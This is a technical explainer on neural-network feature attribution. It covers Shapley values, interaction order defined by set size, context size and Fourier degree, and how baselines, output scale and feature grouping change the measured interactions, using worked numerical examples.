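# The order of feature interactions in neural network attributions, and how opposing effects cancel

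## Attributions, masked inputs and feature interactions

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Each of these scores is called an attribution. A neural network takes in many features, such as the words of a film review or the entries in a patient's record, and computes a number from them, such as a score for how positive the review is. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes the task as distributing the prediction score among the features, and mentions checking for bias as one reason to do this. If much of a text classifier's score goes to words that mark a person's race or religion, the classifier may be biased.

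A list of attributions gives one number per feature, but a network can respond to features in combination. For example, "good" raises the score of a review and "not good" lowers it, so the word "good" has no fixed effect. Researchers call such joint effects interactions, and the order of an interaction is the number of features involved. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel, so a feature that the network uses may receive an attribution near zero. How far one can trust a list of attributions depends a good deal on the order of the interactions and how much of their effect cancels.

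### Masking

The most direct way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it and see how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 explanation methods that do this, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they measure, and how they summarize the measurements.

Most models need a value for every feature to produce a prediction, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value with a stand-in, called the baseline value. A masked input is a copy of the input in which some features have their baseline values. Dhamdhere and colleagues masked a word in a sentiment network by setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, to zero. In a model of house prices,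 they replaced each masked feature with its average over the training data.

Neither stand-in is neutral. A zero embedding may never have appeared in training, in which case the network's output reflects the unfamiliar input as well as the missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for language models that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model in that paper learned to fill in masked tokens, so its mask symbol already stands for "no information at this position". Masking part of a text entry can also change its meaning instead of removing information. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of "Age: 50", where masking only the "5" can leave "Age: 0". The method therefore omits the whole entry.

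One can also average the output over many replacement values from the data instead of using a single one. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, distinguish between drawing replacements without regard to the remaining features and drawing only replacements that plausibly occur alongside them. The definitions below need only one fixed baseline.

### The value function

The value function v is defined for a fixed input, a fixed baseline and one chosen output number of the network. For any set S of features, v(S) is that output when the features in S keep their actual values and all others have their baseline values. It is the ordinary prediction when S contains every feature, and the output on the fully masked input when S is empty.

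The output must be a single number, so for a network with many outputs, one has to choose which number to use. For a classifier, it is commonly the raw score of one class, before conversion into probabilities. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-odds of a language model's correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer.

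Take a network with three input features, A, B and C. Three features have eight subsets, so eight runs of the network give the complete value function. The numbers here are invented:

| Features left unmasked | Output v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 1 |
| A, C | 1 |
| B, C | 2 |
| A, B, C | 4 |

In the table, C produces nothing by itself and adds nothing to A alone or B alone. A and B together produce less than B alone. But all three together produce 4, twice the most that any smaller set produces.

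### From masked outputs to the Shapley value

The marginal contribution of a feature i to a set S is the change in output from adding i to S, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change depends on S, so an attribution method must specify which sets to use.

A simple method masks one feature at a time and leaves the rest in place. In the example, this gives A a score of 4 − 2 = 2, and B and C scores of 4 − 1 = 3 each. These add up to 8, although the output rises by only 4 from the fully masked input to the full one. Unmasking each feature alone, starting from the fully masked input, gives scores of 1, 2 and 0, which add up to 3. Both sets of scores are correct measurements, but neither divides the prediction among the features.

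The Shapley value does. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a rule for sharing the payoff of a cooperative game among the players; in attribution the features take the place of the players and the network's output takes the place of the payoff. Start from the fully masked input and unmask the features one by one in some order, crediting each with the change it brings. Then do the same for every other order and average the credits. Three features can arrive in six orders:

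| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In the third row, for instance, B is added first and raises the output from 0 to 2. A then lowers it to 1, so its credit is −1, and C raises it to 4. The averages in the last row are the Shapley values: 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C.

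Many orders share the same marginal contribution, since it does not matter in which sequence the earlier features arrived. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula, in which n is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three features, it equals 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each one-feature set and 1/3 for the two-feature set. For A this gives 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, which matches the table.

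Every row of the table sums to 4 because each step starts from the output at which the previous one ended, so the averages also sum to 4. This property, called efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the output on the full input minus the output on the fully masked one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it with three other requirements. Features that make the same marginal contribution to every set should receive the same score, a feature that never changes the output should receive zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions should be the same weighted sum of their scores. Shapley proved that only his rule meets all four. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a closely related uniqueness result.

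The proof holds for a given value function but does not establish which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model "give very different results", and that some assign non-zero scores to features the model does not use. They recommend a version with a fixed baseline, which *Shapley in Context* (2026) has since applied to language models that assess financial text. This version still requires choosing a baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If both baseline values are 0, each feature receives half the credit, because masking either one reduces the product to 0. If the first baseline value is 1 instead, the second feature receives all the credit, because masking the first no longer changes the input. Any feature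 whose value equals its baseline likewise receives no credit, even if the model relies on it heavily for other inputs.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features, or 1,048,576 subsets for 20 features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. With more features, one can average over a random sample of feature orderings. This estimate is right on average, and its variance halves each time the number of sampled orderings doubles.

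### Synergy and redundancy

A's marginal contribution changes from set to set because the features interact. For two features i and j the simplest measure of this is

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none)

which is what the two add together, minus what each adds alone. If the result is zero, each adds the same whether or not the other is there. A positive result is synergy: together the features add more than the sum of their separate effects. A negative result is redundancy, and they add less.

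Suppose a network scores how negative a review is, with an output of 0 when every word is masked. "Good" alone gives −2, "not" alone gives 0.5, and "not good" gives 2. The interaction is 2 − 0.5 − (−2) + 0 = 3.5, a strong synergy that could not be predicted from the words' individual scores. Two words with the same meaning can be redundant. If "dull" and "tedious" give 2 each and 2.5 together, the interaction is 2.5 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1.5, because the second word adds only 0.5 when the first is already present.

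The sign of an interaction depends on which output is chosen. If the network had scored how positive the review is, with every number above reversed, the interaction would have been −3.5 for "not good" and +1.5 for the two synonyms. It is worth checking which output was used before calling a pair synergistic or redundant.

Negation appears as an interaction in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues averaged the four-term difference over different sets of other words already present. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation was 0.778 of the total change in the sentiment score. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) uses a similar approach with a different scoring method, on a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. It calculates the interaction as the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" minus the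 scores of the negation and of the words it negates. These interaction scores clearly separated negations that turned a phrase positive from those that turned it negative.

Whether a network has learned such an interaction can decide its prediction. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) tested two sentiment networks on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. The researchers measured interactions using gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in the input, along a path from the baseline to the actual sentence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, though "bad" by itself pushed the prediction towards negative. The smaller network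 mostly showed negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

Interactions can also reflect redundancy between features. Janizek and colleagues found that when several negative adjectives described the same film, each adjective lowered the positive score but the interactions among them raised it, so each additional adjective lowered the score less than it would have alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw the same pattern in most of the influential feature pairs of their house-price model, which was a random forest (an average of many decision trees), not a neural network. They think this happens because the features are correlated, so one feature partly repeats the information in another.

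In the three-feature example, A and B are redundant, since their interaction is 1 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −2. The other two pairs have no interaction: A and C give 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, and B and C give 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0.

### What the scores leave open

A much simpler network that adds 1 when A is present, 2 when B is present and 1 when C is present has the same Shapley values as this one: 1, 2 and 1. A always contributes exactly 1 in the simpler network, whereas in this one its marginal contribution is 1 when it arrives first or after only C, −1 when it arrives after only B, and 2 when it arrives last, which averages to 1 over all orders. Nobody can tell from the three scores alone which network produced them. Enouen and Liu, who define synergy and redundancy using variances and covariances across a data set, reach the related conclusion that Shapley values do not separate the two. One question is therefore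 how much a single score hides, and in particular how often a modest score is the sum of larger effects with opposite signs.

Including pair interactions does not always account for the output either. Adding the separate effects in the example (1, 2 and 0) to the pair interactions (−2, 0 and 0) gives 1, while the network's output is 4. The missing 3 appears only when all three features are present. Real tasks can have this structure. *SPEX* (2025) gives a question-answering example with a text of 128 sentences, where the strongest three-way interaction the method found was between the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. A text of that length has 8,128 pairs of sentences and 341,376 groups of three, and the number rises steeply for larger groups. Whether anyone can write down what such a network responds to therefore also depends on the size of the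 groups it relies on.

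## Three ways to define the order of an interaction

In the example with features A, B and C, single features and pairs left 3 of the output unexplained. Explaining the rest requires a measure of what larger groups do together. Researchers use several such measures, which define an interaction's complexity as the number of features in the group, the number of other features present when a pair acts, or the degree of a term in a Fourier expansion. Papers use "order" for both the first and the second of these, although the two can differ widely for the same network. The safest usage is to reserve "order" for group size and call the other two "context size" and "degree".

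### The size of the set

The four-term difference for pairs extends to sets of any size. The interaction effect of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. The output for S counts positively, the outputs for subsets with one feature fewer count negatively, those with two fewer count positively again, and so on. For a single feature this gives v(i) − v(none), and for a pair it gives the four-term difference. For all three features in the example,

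I(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none) = 4 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 − 0 = 3

which is the missing amount. The other non-zero effects are I(A) = 1, I(B) = 2 and I(AB) = −2.

Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi. It is also called a Möbius coefficient. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) apply it to neural networks and define the order of an interaction as |S|. Their group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published more than twenty papers on such interactions.

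The outputs can be recovered from the effects by adding them up:

v(S) = v(none) + Σ I(T), over all non-empty subsets T of S

To see why, replace each I(T) by its definition and count how often the output for some smaller set L appears. If S has d features that L lacks, v(L) appears once with a plus sign, d times with a minus sign, then d(d − 1)/2 times with a plus sign, and so on. These counts are the terms of (1 − 1)^d, which is zero, so only v(S) survives. If each letter stands for 1 when its feature is unmasked and 0 when it is masked, the whole example fits on one line:

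v = A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC

With A and B unmasked, this gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, as in the table of outputs. The product ABC equals 1 only if A, B and C are all unmasked, so researchers also call these effects AND interactions.

No other set of coefficients reproduces every output. The coefficient of a single feature has to be v(i) − v(none), which leaves only one possible value for each pair, then for each group of three, and so on. But the formula only converts 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ coefficients, so the match is exact for any function, even one that returns a random number for every masked input. An exact match is therefore no evidence about how a network works. The empirical question is whether most coefficients are close to zero.

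The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, regardless of their powers. If a model computes x₁³x₂ and both baseline values are zero, it has one interaction, of order 2, although the polynomial has degree 4. More generally, Ren and colleagues prove that for smooth functions, I(S) is the sum of all the terms of the Taylor expansion around the baseline that contain every feature in S and no others.

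An interaction of any order can have a positive or negative effect. Ren and colleagues examined PointNet++, a network that classifies 3D point clouds, and treated each part of a motorbike as one feature. The combination of the light and front wheel usually had a positive effect on the output, while the combination of the front wheel, back frame and mid frame usually had a negative effect.

Interactions among many features are hard to measure because I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs. Ren and colleagues point out that if each output contains independent random noise, the variance of the noise in I(S) is 2^|S| times as large as in a single output. For a set of ten features, the variance grows by a factor of 1,024 and the standard deviation by a factor of 32. Slight noise in the outputs could therefore make a network appear to have many high-order interactions even if it has none.

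### AND and OR

Some effects need only one feature out of a group. A network that recognizes the sky might respond to any blue patch, with a second blue patch adding nothing. Ren and colleagues use this case to show that I(S) can need many terms to describe a simple effect. For two patches P and Q, "at least one is present" equals P + Q − PQ, which requires three AND interactions. Ten patches require 1,023, each with an effect of +1 or −1, spread over every order from 1 to 10.

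An OR interaction describes the same behaviour with one coefficient, which counts whenever at least one feature of the set is unmasked. If v consists only of such effects and is 0 when everything is masked, they are

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(N without T)

where N is the set of all features and T again runs over the subsets of S. This is the AND formula with the masked and unmasked states exchanged and the sign reversed, as Qin and colleagues and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) both show. For a single feature it gives v(N) − v(N without i), the loss from masking that feature alone.

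The AND-OR model uses both kinds of effect. The output for each masked input is split into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S). The AND formula is applied to v_and and the OR formula to v_or. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) state the underlying theorem that the effects reproduce all 2ⁿ outputs exactly for any such split.

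The split is therefore not unique, and the example shows how much depends on it. All three of these models give the correct output for all eight masked inputs:

| Model | Formula | Number of effects | Sum of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC | 4 | 8 |
| OR only | 2A + 3B + 3C − (A or B) − 3(A or C) − 3(B or C) + 3(A or B or C) | 7 | 18 |
| Mixed | −A + 2(A or B) + 3ABC | 3 | 6 |

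A alone has an effect of 1 in the first model, 2 in the second and −1 in the third. C alone has an effect of 3 in the second model and no effect in the other two. The second model's single-feature values, 2, 3 and 3, are the scores from masking one feature at a time.

The group in Shanghai looks for the split with the smallest sum of absolute effects, which among these three models would be the mixed one. This rule reflects a reasonable preference for short descriptions, but a different rule could change both the order and the sign that an AND-OR model gives. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network has learned, and describe their method as projecting the network's behaviour onto these interactions.

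### The size of the context

Another line of work looks only at pairs and asks how a pair's interaction changes as other features are added. For features i and j and a set S of other features, the context, the interaction is

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The multi-order interaction I_m(i, j) is the average of Δ over all contexts with exactly m features. With n features in total, m runs from 0 to n − 2. In the example there is only one other feature besides A and B, so there are two values:

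- With no context, Δ is −2, as before.
- With C present, Δ = 4 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 1.

A and B are redundant on their own and synergistic when C is present. Their Shapley interaction index, which averages their interaction over all context sizes with equal weight, is −0.5.

Deng, Ren and colleagues call the context size m the order of the interaction, both in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and in its conference version, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021). They use "low-order" and "high-order" for the same pair of features under small and large contexts, not for different groups of features. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) counts the pair itself as part of the context, so its order is m + 2. A pair with no context has order 0 in the first two papers and order 2 in the third. Ren and colleagues,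 who define order as set size, also use "average output of the m-th order" for the average output with m features unmasked.

The two definitions are connected by a short calculation. Replace each of the four outputs in Δ by the sum of its interaction effects I(T). A set T that contains neither i nor j appears in all four outputs, twice with each sign, and cancels. A set that contains only one of them appears in two outputs with opposite signs and cancels as well. What remains, as *GRALIS* (2026) also derives, is

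Δ(i, j, S) = Σ I(T), over all sets T that contain i and j and otherwise only features from S

For the pair AB with C present, this is I(AB) + I(ABC) = −2 + 3 = 1.

The next step is to average over contexts of size m. Suppose T contains the pair and k other features. It contributes only when all k of them are in the context, and the share of contexts of size m for which this is true is (m choose k) / (n − 2 choose k). So

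I_m(i, j) = Σ [ (m choose k) / (n − 2 choose k) ] × I(T), over all T that contain i and j, with k = |T| − 2

With twelve features, ten of which can serve as context, the weights are:

| Features in T | m = 0 | m = 5 | m = 9 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first row matters most for reading the literature, because a pure two-feature effect has a weight of 1 at every context size. If a network only multiplied pairs of features, I_m would be just as large for m = 10 as for m = 0, and a paper that calls m the order would report strong high-order interactions. A three-feature effect grows in proportion to m, and an effect of all twelve features appears only when every other feature is present. A large I_m at a large context size can therefore come from feature sets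 of any size.

The change from one context size to the next is more informative. *Technical Note* (2020) discusses this mixing of effects and proposes a "purified" measure that keeps only the part due to contexts of exactly m features. For m = 1 it is I_1 − I_0, and for m = 2 it is I_2 − 2I_1 + I_0. In the example, I_1 − I_0 = 1 − (−2) = 3, which equals I(ABC). With more features, the result is the average of I(T) over all sets that contain the pair and m others, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. If A and B have an effect of +3 with C and −3 with D, and no other effects exist, I_m(A, B) is zero at every context size.

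Both definitions can divide up the full output, but they divide it differently. Deng and colleagues write the output as v(none), plus the separate effects of the single features, plus a weighted sum of the I_m over all pairs and context sizes. If each pair counts once, the weight for context size m is 2(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)). In the example the pairs AB, AC and BC have values of −2, 0 and 0 without context, and 1, 3 and 3 with the remaining feature present. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3:

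| Part of the output | By set size | By context size |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 3 | 3 |
| Next level | −2 (sets of two) | −4/3 (no context) |
| Highest level | 3 (set of three) | 7/3 (one feature as context) |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

In a network with ten features, the calculation by context size assigns only 20% of a single pair effect to m = 0 and spreads the other 80% over contexts of one to eight features. When order is defined by set size, the whole effect has order 2.

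### The degree of a Fourier term

*SPEX*, the method from the question-answering example, takes a third approach and writes the value function as a Fourier expansion. A Fourier series normally breaks a signal into waves, but this one uses parity functions instead. The parity function of a set T is +1 when an even number of the features in T are unmasked and −1 when an odd number are. The value function is the sum of these parity functions, each weighted by a coefficient F(T), and the degree of a term is the number of features in T.

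To calculate F(T), multiply each of the 2ⁿ outputs by the value of the parity function for that masked input, and take the average. For the example, the results are:

| Set | I | F |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.375 |
| A | 1 | −0.375 |
| B | 2 | −0.875 |
| C | 0 | −0.375 |
| AB | −2 | −0.125 |
| AC | 0 | 0.375 |
| BC | 0 | 0.375 |
| ABC | 3 | −0.375 |

Only four AND coefficients are non-zero, whereas all eight Fourier coefficients are. The pair AB has a large AND coefficient and the smallest Fourier coefficient, while AC has no AND interaction but a Fourier coefficient three times that of AB. The two definitions differ on AC because I(AC) compares outputs with B masked, whereas F(AC) averages over inputs with B masked and unmasked, and so includes part of the three-way effect. C has a negative Fourier coefficient because unmasking it changes its parity function from +1 to −1. The coefficient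 of −0.375 means that unmasking C raises the output by 0.75, averaged over the four combinations of A and B.

The conversion from AND coefficients follows from writing a feature as (1 − p)/2, where p is its parity function. For two features,

AB = ¼ × (1 − p_A − p_B + p_AB)

where p_AB is the parity function of the pair. An AND of k features therefore becomes 2^k Fourier terms, each with a coefficient of size 2^−k. An AND of ten features becomes 1,024 terms of size 1/1,024, and 672 of these have degree 4, 5 or 6. Only one has degree 10. For a whole network, the contributions add up:

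F(T) = (−1)^|T| × Σ I(S) / 2^|S|, over all S that contain T

Going in the other direction,

I(S) = (−2)^|S| × Σ F(T), over all T that contain S

The Fourier coefficient F for a pair is one quarter of the equally weighted average of Δ over all contexts. For AB this is ¼ × (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.125. When there are many features, most contexts contain about half of them, so F mainly reflects the pair's behaviour at medium context sizes.

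Swapping the masked and unmasked states only changes the signs of the odd-degree Fourier terms. An AND and an OR of the same ten features therefore have coefficients of the same size in every term except the constant, so degree does not depend on how one splits the output between ANDs and ORs.

Parity itself is the extreme case. A parity function of ten features returns 1 if an even number of them are unmasked and −1 if an odd number are. Its Fourier expansion is a single term of degree 10 with a coefficient of 1. We can convert it into AND interactions by writing each feature's parity function as 1 − 2x, where x is 1 for an unmasked feature and 0 for a masked one, and multiplying the ten factors. The coefficient of every set S, including the constant for the empty set, is then (−2)^|S|. All 1,024 coefficients are non-zero, and the largest is 1,024. Their absolute values add up to (1 + 2)^10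 = 3^10 = 59,049, but almost everything cancels, so the output is always 1 or −1.

Defining order by context size gives yet another description of the same function. For any pair and any context of m features, Δ is 4 if m is even and −4 if m is odd, so the pair interacts equally strongly at every context size, but the sign alternates as m increases.

Ren and colleagues list parity as one case where AND interactions are not sparse, meaning that many are far from zero. They consider it unrepresentative of classification tasks because it contains no particular pattern for a network to detect. They may be right about photographs and film reviews, but parity still shows that the choice of representation can produce thousands of units of positive and negative AND effects when a different representation needs only one term.

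*SPEX* uses the Fourier expansion mainly because of noise. It reports that an earlier algorithm, which searched for AND coefficients, failed in practice because the AND functions overlap (they are not orthogonal), which amplifies noise in the outputs. Suppose a network with ten features has one pair effect of 1, and each output contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. I for the pair is 1, and its noise has a standard deviation of 2 because it uses only four outputs. F is 0.25, and its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03 because it averages all 1,024. This advantage shrinks for larger sets and disappears for the set of all ten features, where I and F differ only by a factor of 1,024 that scales the effect and the noise equally.

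### What "low order" refers to

The table compares the definitions for four functions. The last three rows assume a network with ten features.

| | Set size (order) | Context size | Fourier degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | features in the set S of I(S) | other features present when a pair acts | features in one parity term |
| Possible values for n features | 1 to n | 0 to n − 2 | 0 to n |
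| Outputs needed for one score | 2^\|S\| | four for each context of size m | all 2ⁿ |
| A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC | strongest single effect at order 3 | AB is −2 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1 | largest non-constant term at degree 1 |
| AND of two features | one effect, order 2 | 1 at every m from 0 to 8 | four terms of size 1/4, degrees 0 to 2 |
| AND of ten features | one effect, order 10 | 0 up to m = 7, then 1 at m = 8 | 1,024 terms of size 1/1,024, mostly degrees 4 to 6 |
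| Parity of ten features | 1,024 coefficients, absolute sum 59,049 | 4 or −4 at every m | one term, degree 10 |

Whether an interaction is "low order" depends on how order is defined. An AND of two features is as simple as an interaction can be, yet it is present at the largest context size. An AND of ten features has the highest possible order, but 638 of its 1,024 Fourier terms have degree 5 or less.

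Only a strict upper limit on order carries over from one definition to another. If no AND interaction has more than three features, then no Fourier term has a degree above 3, and vice versa. The interaction of a pair can then only change linearly as the context grows. Statements about where most of the effect lies do not carry over, and neither do counts of interactions, though the counts differ only modestly when the sets are small. Fifty AND interactions of order 3 or less correspond to at most 400 Fourier terms, whereas a single AND of ten features produces 1,024.

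The choice of definition affects how findings from different papers can be compared. *SPEX* cites the Shanghai group's theoretical work on sparse interactions as partial evidence that value functions are sparse and low in degree. But that work concerns I(S), so it supports the claim about Fourier terms only to the extent that its results still hold after I(S) is converted to Fourier terms. Deng and colleagues report strong pair interactions at both small and large context sizes. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that interactions among large sets were usually close to zero in three language models, because ordinary pair effects would be enough to produce strong interactions at large context sizes.

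## How masking, feature grouping and output scale change the measured order

Every definition of order starts from the value function v, which depends on the baseline values the experimenter substitutes for masked features, the number they treat as the output, and what they count as one feature. The same prediction from the same network can therefore yield interactions of different orders.

### The baseline

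In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, the baseline affects the order of the measured effects as well as how much credit each feature receives. At the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives only a second-order interaction, I(12) = 1, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives only a first-order effect, I(2) = 1.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give formulas for a model with a product term. For f = x₁x₂ and a baseline of (b₁, b₂), they reduce to

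I(1) = b₂(x₁ − b₁), I(2) = b₁(x₂ − b₂), I(12) = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

At the input (1, 1), four baselines give four different descriptions:

| Baseline | v(none) | I(1) | I(2) | I(12) | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

The last row has the largest effects, and they cancel completely. Both features therefore have a Shapley value of zero, even though they are the only features the model uses.

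The formula for I(12) also shows that the interaction shrinks as either feature approaches its baseline value. If the baseline is the average over the data, typical inputs tend to show weak interactions and unusual inputs strong ones, even though the model treats them the same way.

Statisticians face the same problem in regression. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) points out that x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which has two single-feature effects and an interaction, is the same function as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has only an interaction. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the first version and all of it in the second. The paper recommends functional ANOVA, which splits a function into effects of single features and groups so that the interaction terms vary as little as possible. This convention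 is sensible, but it favours low orders by design.

If a function is a sum of parts that each depend on at most k features, no fixed baseline produces an interaction of order above k. The choice of baseline can only make the order look lower or move effects between orders up to k.

One response is to learn the baseline. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), from the Shanghai group, found that most masking methods fail to remove a network's existing patterns without triggering new ones. It defines the best baseline values as those that remove the most patterns, and proposes an approximate way to learn them. A learned baseline may well represent a missing input better than zero does. But if the baseline was chosen to leave few patterns, a low count of interactions partly results from that choice.

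### The output scale

Suppose two features each add 2 to a classifier's log-odds, which start at 0. The log-odds are 0 with neither feature, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. As probabilities, the same outputs are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the interaction is about −0.28. The features look redundant because a probability cannot rise above 1. If the log-odds had started at −4, the interaction in probabilities would have been about +0.28, and the features would look synergistic.

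When the output is measured as a probability, a network that only adds feature contributions to the log-odds has interactions of every order, and the effects largely cancel. If three features each add 2 to log-odds that start at 0, each feature alone raises the probability by 0.38, each pair has an interaction of −0.28, and the group of three has an interaction of +0.19. The absolute values of all these effects add up to 2.18, but the probability rises by only 0.50.

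Log-odds and raw class scores can also give different interactions when there are more than two classes. Suppose three classes all have a raw score of 0, one feature adds 2 to the second class and another adds 2 to the third. The raw score of the first class never changes, so it has no interaction, but the log-odds of the first class against the other two combined have an interaction of 0.87.

Transforming the output can remove some interactions but not others. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics text, shows this with 1,000 simulated data points whose outcome is the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The interaction is significant in a regression on the outcome but not in a regression on its logarithm. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls such interactions removable and notes that an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect is never removable.

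If a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, no increasing transformation of the output can remove the interaction, because it cannot turn a rise and a fall into the same change. In the earlier example of a network that scores how negative a review is, "good" lowers the score by 2 when it is alone and raises it by 1.5 after "not", so the interaction remains on every such scale. With "dull" and "tedious", the second word adds 0.5 instead of 2, and stretching the upper end of the scale would remove the interaction by making the two steps equal. In the example with A, B and C, the interaction between A and B cannot be removed, because A raises the output by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 after B.

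*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) argues that much apparent interaction comes from a distorted scale. Its method learns an increasing transformation of v that brings the outputs as close as possible to a sum of one score per feature, and limits how many scores can differ from zero. One of the paper's examples is an output that each feature multiplies by a fixed factor. If ten features each double an output that starts at 1, there are 1,023 AND interactions of size 1, spread over orders 1 to 10. Taking the logarithm of the output removes all the interactions above order 1.

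She tested the method on value functions that measure a model's performance on a whole data set rather than on a single prediction. For a boosted-tree model of Boston house prices, she first used the negative squared error and then an exponential version of it that ranks feature sets in the same order. With ordinary Shapley values, the distance to employment centres went from a minor feature to a leading one, and several features received negative scores. Her method's attributions barely changed.

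This is good evidence that scale alone can reorder attributions, though it comes from tree models and global scores. It is weaker evidence that the removed interactions were spurious. She also shows that the method can handle an output equal to the largest contribution among the unmasked features. The sky detector works this way, and its second blue patch really does add nothing once the first is visible. A transformation can therefore remove a real interaction as easily as one caused by the scale.

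### What counts as one feature

Merging A and B into a single feature D leaves four outputs: 0 with everything masked, 1 for D, 0 for C and 4 for both. The old and new descriptions are

v = A + 2B − 2AB + 3ABC

v = D + 3CD

The terms A, 2B and −2AB have combined into a single effect of 1, and the third-order effect now has order 2. The sum of absolute effects falls from 8 to 4, and the redundancy between A and B is no longer visible in the new description. C's Shapley value rises from 1 to 1.5 because the order-2 effect is split between two features, whereas before it was split among three.

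In general, an interaction between merged features is the sum of all the original interactions that include at least one feature from each merged group and none from outside them. Merging therefore cannot raise the highest order or the sum of absolute effects, and it lowers the sum whenever the combined effects have opposite signs. The result also depends on which features are merged. Merging A and C instead gives a pair effect with B of −2 + 3 = 1, so the redundancy becomes a synergy. In text, treating "not good" as one feature turns the strong interaction between its words into a first-order effect.

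*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) deliberately merges features that its algorithm finds to interact, and gives each group a joint score. For the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with each feature averaging 0, all three Shapley values are 1, although changing x₂ or x₃ to 0 lowers the output by 2 and changing x₁ to 0 lowers it by only 1. The algorithm instead gives x₁ a score of 1 and the pair {x₂, x₃} a joint score of 2. The groups don't interact with each other, so every effect between them has been removed and the remaining effects have order 1, with the interactions now inside the groups. If all features interact, the method returns one group that contains the whole input.

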